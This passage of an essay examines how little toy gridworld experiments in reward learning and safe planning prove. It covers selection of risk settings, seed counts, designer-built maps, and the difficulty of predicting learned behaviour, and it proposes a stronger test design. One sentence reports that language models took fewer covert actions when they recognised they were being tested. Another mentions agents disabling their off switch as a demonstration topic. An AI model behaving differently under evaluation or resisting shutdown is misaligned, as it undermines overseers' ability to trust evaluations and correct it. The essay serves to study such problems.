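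A stronger planner may behave differently on the same map. *AI Risk Demos* suggests that a program searching 1,000 possible futures could usually choose an acceptable strategy, while the same program searching 10,000 could usually find the harmful one. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but the concern is reasonable. A program can pass a test because it isn't capable enough to find the loophole, and that result would be misleading after an upgrade.

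The cautious methods do not ensure safety either. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* states that its method offers no guarantee and that the resulting behaviour may not match a person's intuition about what is safe.

### What stays unknown after a good result

A toy environment can't establish how often a failure would happen in the real world, because the experimenter decides how often the hazard appears. Lavaland's test maps were 5% lava by design, so the share of runs that entered lava can't be converted into an accident rate. Estimating that rate would require data on how often real robots meet conditions that their designers left out.

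**How much caution is worth.** The average benefit of avoiding a suspicious surface is p × L − c, where p is the probability that the surface is harmful, L is the loss if it is, and c is the loss from taking the detour. In the yard, this is 0.1 × 30 − 4 = −1, so the detour is worse on average than crossing the surface. If L were 300, the benefit would be 26. In a toy environment, the experimenter chooses all three numbers and can make caution look wasteful or essential.

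In most of these tests, the experimenters wrote both the true reward and the family of rewards the method considered, so they could make sure the family included the true reward. A real engineer can't make sure of this, and the method's confidence doesn't show whether the true reward is included, as Mindermann and colleagues found when they left it out.

Inference that solves a planning problem for each of 2,000 candidate rewards takes about 33 minutes if planning takes one second, and 83 days if it takes an hour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the calculation in inverse reward design doubly intractable, and it needs further planning to compute each candidate's normalising constant. Bayesian REX avoids the repeated planning.

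Good behaviour on an obviously artificial grid is weak evidence that a capable language model will behave the same way outside the test. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that language models took fewer covert actions when they recognised that they were being tested.

### Choices that weaken the evidence

Brown, Niekum and Petrik built the red and white grid to showcase their method. This is legitimate if the grid illustrates a specific problem. Patterson and colleagues recommend such diagnostic environments, which isolate or exaggerate the problem an algorithm is meant to solve. They warn against adjusting an environment and an algorithm together until the results look good, because the environment may come to favour that algorithm. The grid supports the claim that BROIL helps when a demonstration leaves a penalty unclear, but it can't show how BROIL would rank against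 other methods on maps that someone else designed.

Another weakness is choosing the risk setting after seeing the results. Javed and colleagues reported the best lambda for TrashBot and Boxing. Suppose a researcher tries five equally good settings, and the average score for each has a standard error of 1 point. The best-scoring one will appear, on average, about 1.2 points better than it really is.

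On TrashBot, PG-BROIL led the next method by 5 pieces of trash, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so picking the best of several settings can't explain the result. The Boxing result is less secure. If its standard deviation of 13.5 describes differences between the three seeds, the standard error is about 7.8, and the best of five equally good settings would score about 9 points above its true average by chance. Subtracting that would reduce PG-BROIL's lead from 22 points to 13.

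Results from a small number of seeds can mislead even without selection. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) splits ten runs of one algorithm with identical settings into two groups of five, and shows that the groups' average learning curves could look as if they came from different algorithms. Three seeds can also miss an occasional collapse. If one training run in five collapses, three runs have a 51% chance of including no collapse, compared with 11% for ten runs.

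Patterson and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment with soft actor-critic, an algorithm for robot control. The original used five runs on the Half-Cheetah task. With 30 runs, they got a lower average and a wider spread. The average recovered when they added 10,000 random moves at the start, a step included in some of the published code but not mentioned in the original paper. The results were closest to the original when they kept just the best five of the 30 seeds, which they did only to investigate the discrepancy. The competing algorithm did much better with proper tuning, and without the random moves it was probably better than soft actor-critic.

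Leike and colleagues used 20 seeds, more than in most of the other experiments, but discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Patterson and colleagues note that animal researchers sometimes exclude rats that do badly in mazes, because they know of genes that cause poor performance. Researchers in reinforcement learning usually have no comparable reason to discard a run, and a user may need to know that training can collapse.

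One of TrashBot's researchers also drove the robot in the demonstrations, knowing which three features the robot could use and what each comparison should teach. Someone unfamiliar with the project might have collected trash while drifting along the edge of the gray area, which would have made the comparisons harder to interpret. The experiment shows what PG-BROIL can do with a few well-chosen examples, but not how well it works with ordinary ones.

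Researchers also tend to understand and tune their own method better than the methods they compare it with. Patterson and colleagues suggest giving the new method a disadvantage, such as a smaller network. If it still performs better, the measured gap is likely to understate the improvement. None of the main comparisons between cautious and ordinary planners did this.

### Could we predict the result without running it?

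Some critics think running a gridworld is mostly unnecessary. In a forum exchange on the page *All of Ram Rachum's Comments + Replies*, Charlie Steiner objects that people can work out what will happen on a simple grid by thinking about it, and that "surprises are very rare". On this view, someone who wants to explain why an agent might disable its off switch can describe the grid without running it.

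The objection is largely right about demonstrations with a known reward and an exact planner. Anyone who can add up the rewards can see that a robot that follows its reward literally will cross lava that carries no penalty. Even *AI Risk Demos*, which recommends such models, calls the bad strategies "simple and predictable outcomes". These demonstrations can still help persuade people, but they add little for someone who already accepts the argument.

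A result in a toy environment is much less convincing when the agent has to learn. Patterson and colleagues advise starting with an environment where the researcher is highly confident of the outcome, and say that surprising results occur "very often" even there. For example, researchers built Baird's counterexample to produce one known failure, but later found that certain changes to the learning steps seem to fix it, although no theory suggests that they should. Another algorithm should succeed on the problem in theory, but its estimates vary so much that it does poorly in practice.

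The AI Safety Gridworlds also produced odd behaviour. In one room, an opponent puts a reward in whichever of two boxes the agent seems less likely to choose. Rainbow learned to push against a wall until one of its occasional random moves sent it left or right, which made its choice hard to predict. This worked until training reduced the share of random moves to 1%. At that rate, if random moves are equally likely in all four directions, the agent would wait an average of 200 steps for a move left or right, twice the length of an episode. Few people would predict this behaviour from the map, although a person could explain it afterwards.

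Some results in the moved-goal tasks would also have been hard to predict. In CoinRun, one part of the agent's network assigned high value to the end wall, but the agent kept running past it because a different part selected its moves. In Keys and Chests, training on mazes chosen by an adversary, which was meant to find useful ones, worked less well than training on randomly selected mazes. We can often work out the best policy on a small map, but predicting which policy a program will learn is much harder.

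A related complaint is that small maps leave little room for detailed human feedback, so they can't contain a realistic solution. This is a serious limitation for methods that rely on conversation or a detailed understanding of people. Most of the experiments used simulated designers whose mistakes followed the formula used for inference. If that formula works well on a map, the map can't show what a better model of people would add. A small task can still expose errors in the parts of a method that don't depend on detailed feedback, such as its planner or its measure of risk.

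### A more informative test

A better experiment could test whether a posterior over rewards helps the delivery robot in the yard handle surfaces missing from its demonstrations. The numbers below are one practical choice.

1. **Record predictions first.** The researchers write down what they expect and which result would count against their method. They also ask ten outsiders to predict the outcome from a description of the maps. If nearly all of them are right, the experiment is mainly a demonstration.
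2. **Let someone else build the maps.** A separate group makes 50 maps for tuning and 200 for the final test. The test maps contain new surfaces that are harmful, harmless or valuable in equal numbers, and a familiar slippery surface whose cost is known. The developers don't see these maps until they have fixed their method.
3. **Recruit demonstrators from outside the project.** Twenty people steer the robot and receive payment according to the hidden score. The researchers then know what the demonstrators were trying to achieve, but the demonstrations still contain real human mistakes.
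4. **Vary what the method receives.** In half of the conditions, the robot gets a label for each surface, and in the other half it gets only raw sensor readings. Within each half, the list of candidate rewards includes the true reward in one condition and omits it in the other.
5. **Include simple competitors.** The cautious planner competes with a planner for the average reward, a pure worst-case planner and a fixed rule that avoids every unfamiliar surface. All of them receive the same amount of tuning. A planner that knows the true reward shows the best possible result.
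6. **Fix the risk setting in advance.** The researchers choose alpha and lambda on the tuning maps and then leave them alone. They report the other settings too, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the choice.
7. **Use enough runs and keep them all.** Each method gets 30 training runs, and the methods share the same demonstrations, maps and random events. The researchers then calculate a confidence interval for the difference between methods within each pair of runs. If that difference has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 30 pairs give a 95% interval of about ±4 points, compared with ±12 for five pairs.
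8. **Measure missed opportunities as well as harm.** The results include entries into harmful surfaces, valuable surfaces that the robot avoided, the average and the worst 5% of returns, computing time and the number of questions put to people.
9. **Add one complication at a time.** After the first test, the researchers introduce an approximate planner, then motor noise, then a larger map. They record when the method's advantage disappears.

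The most important baseline is the fixed avoidance rule. Suppose a new surface is equally likely to give −30, 0 or +30, and avoiding it takes 4 extra steps at −1 each. Always crossing gives 0 on average, always avoiding gives −4, and a robot that knew the true reward would average about +8.7. If the cautious planner only matches the avoidance rule, its posterior has used computing time without improving the result. If it avoids the harmful surfaces and still collects some of the valuable ones, it must have got useful information from the demonstrations, the sensor readings or its prior. Repeating the test without demonstrations would show how much came from the prior and the sensors alone.
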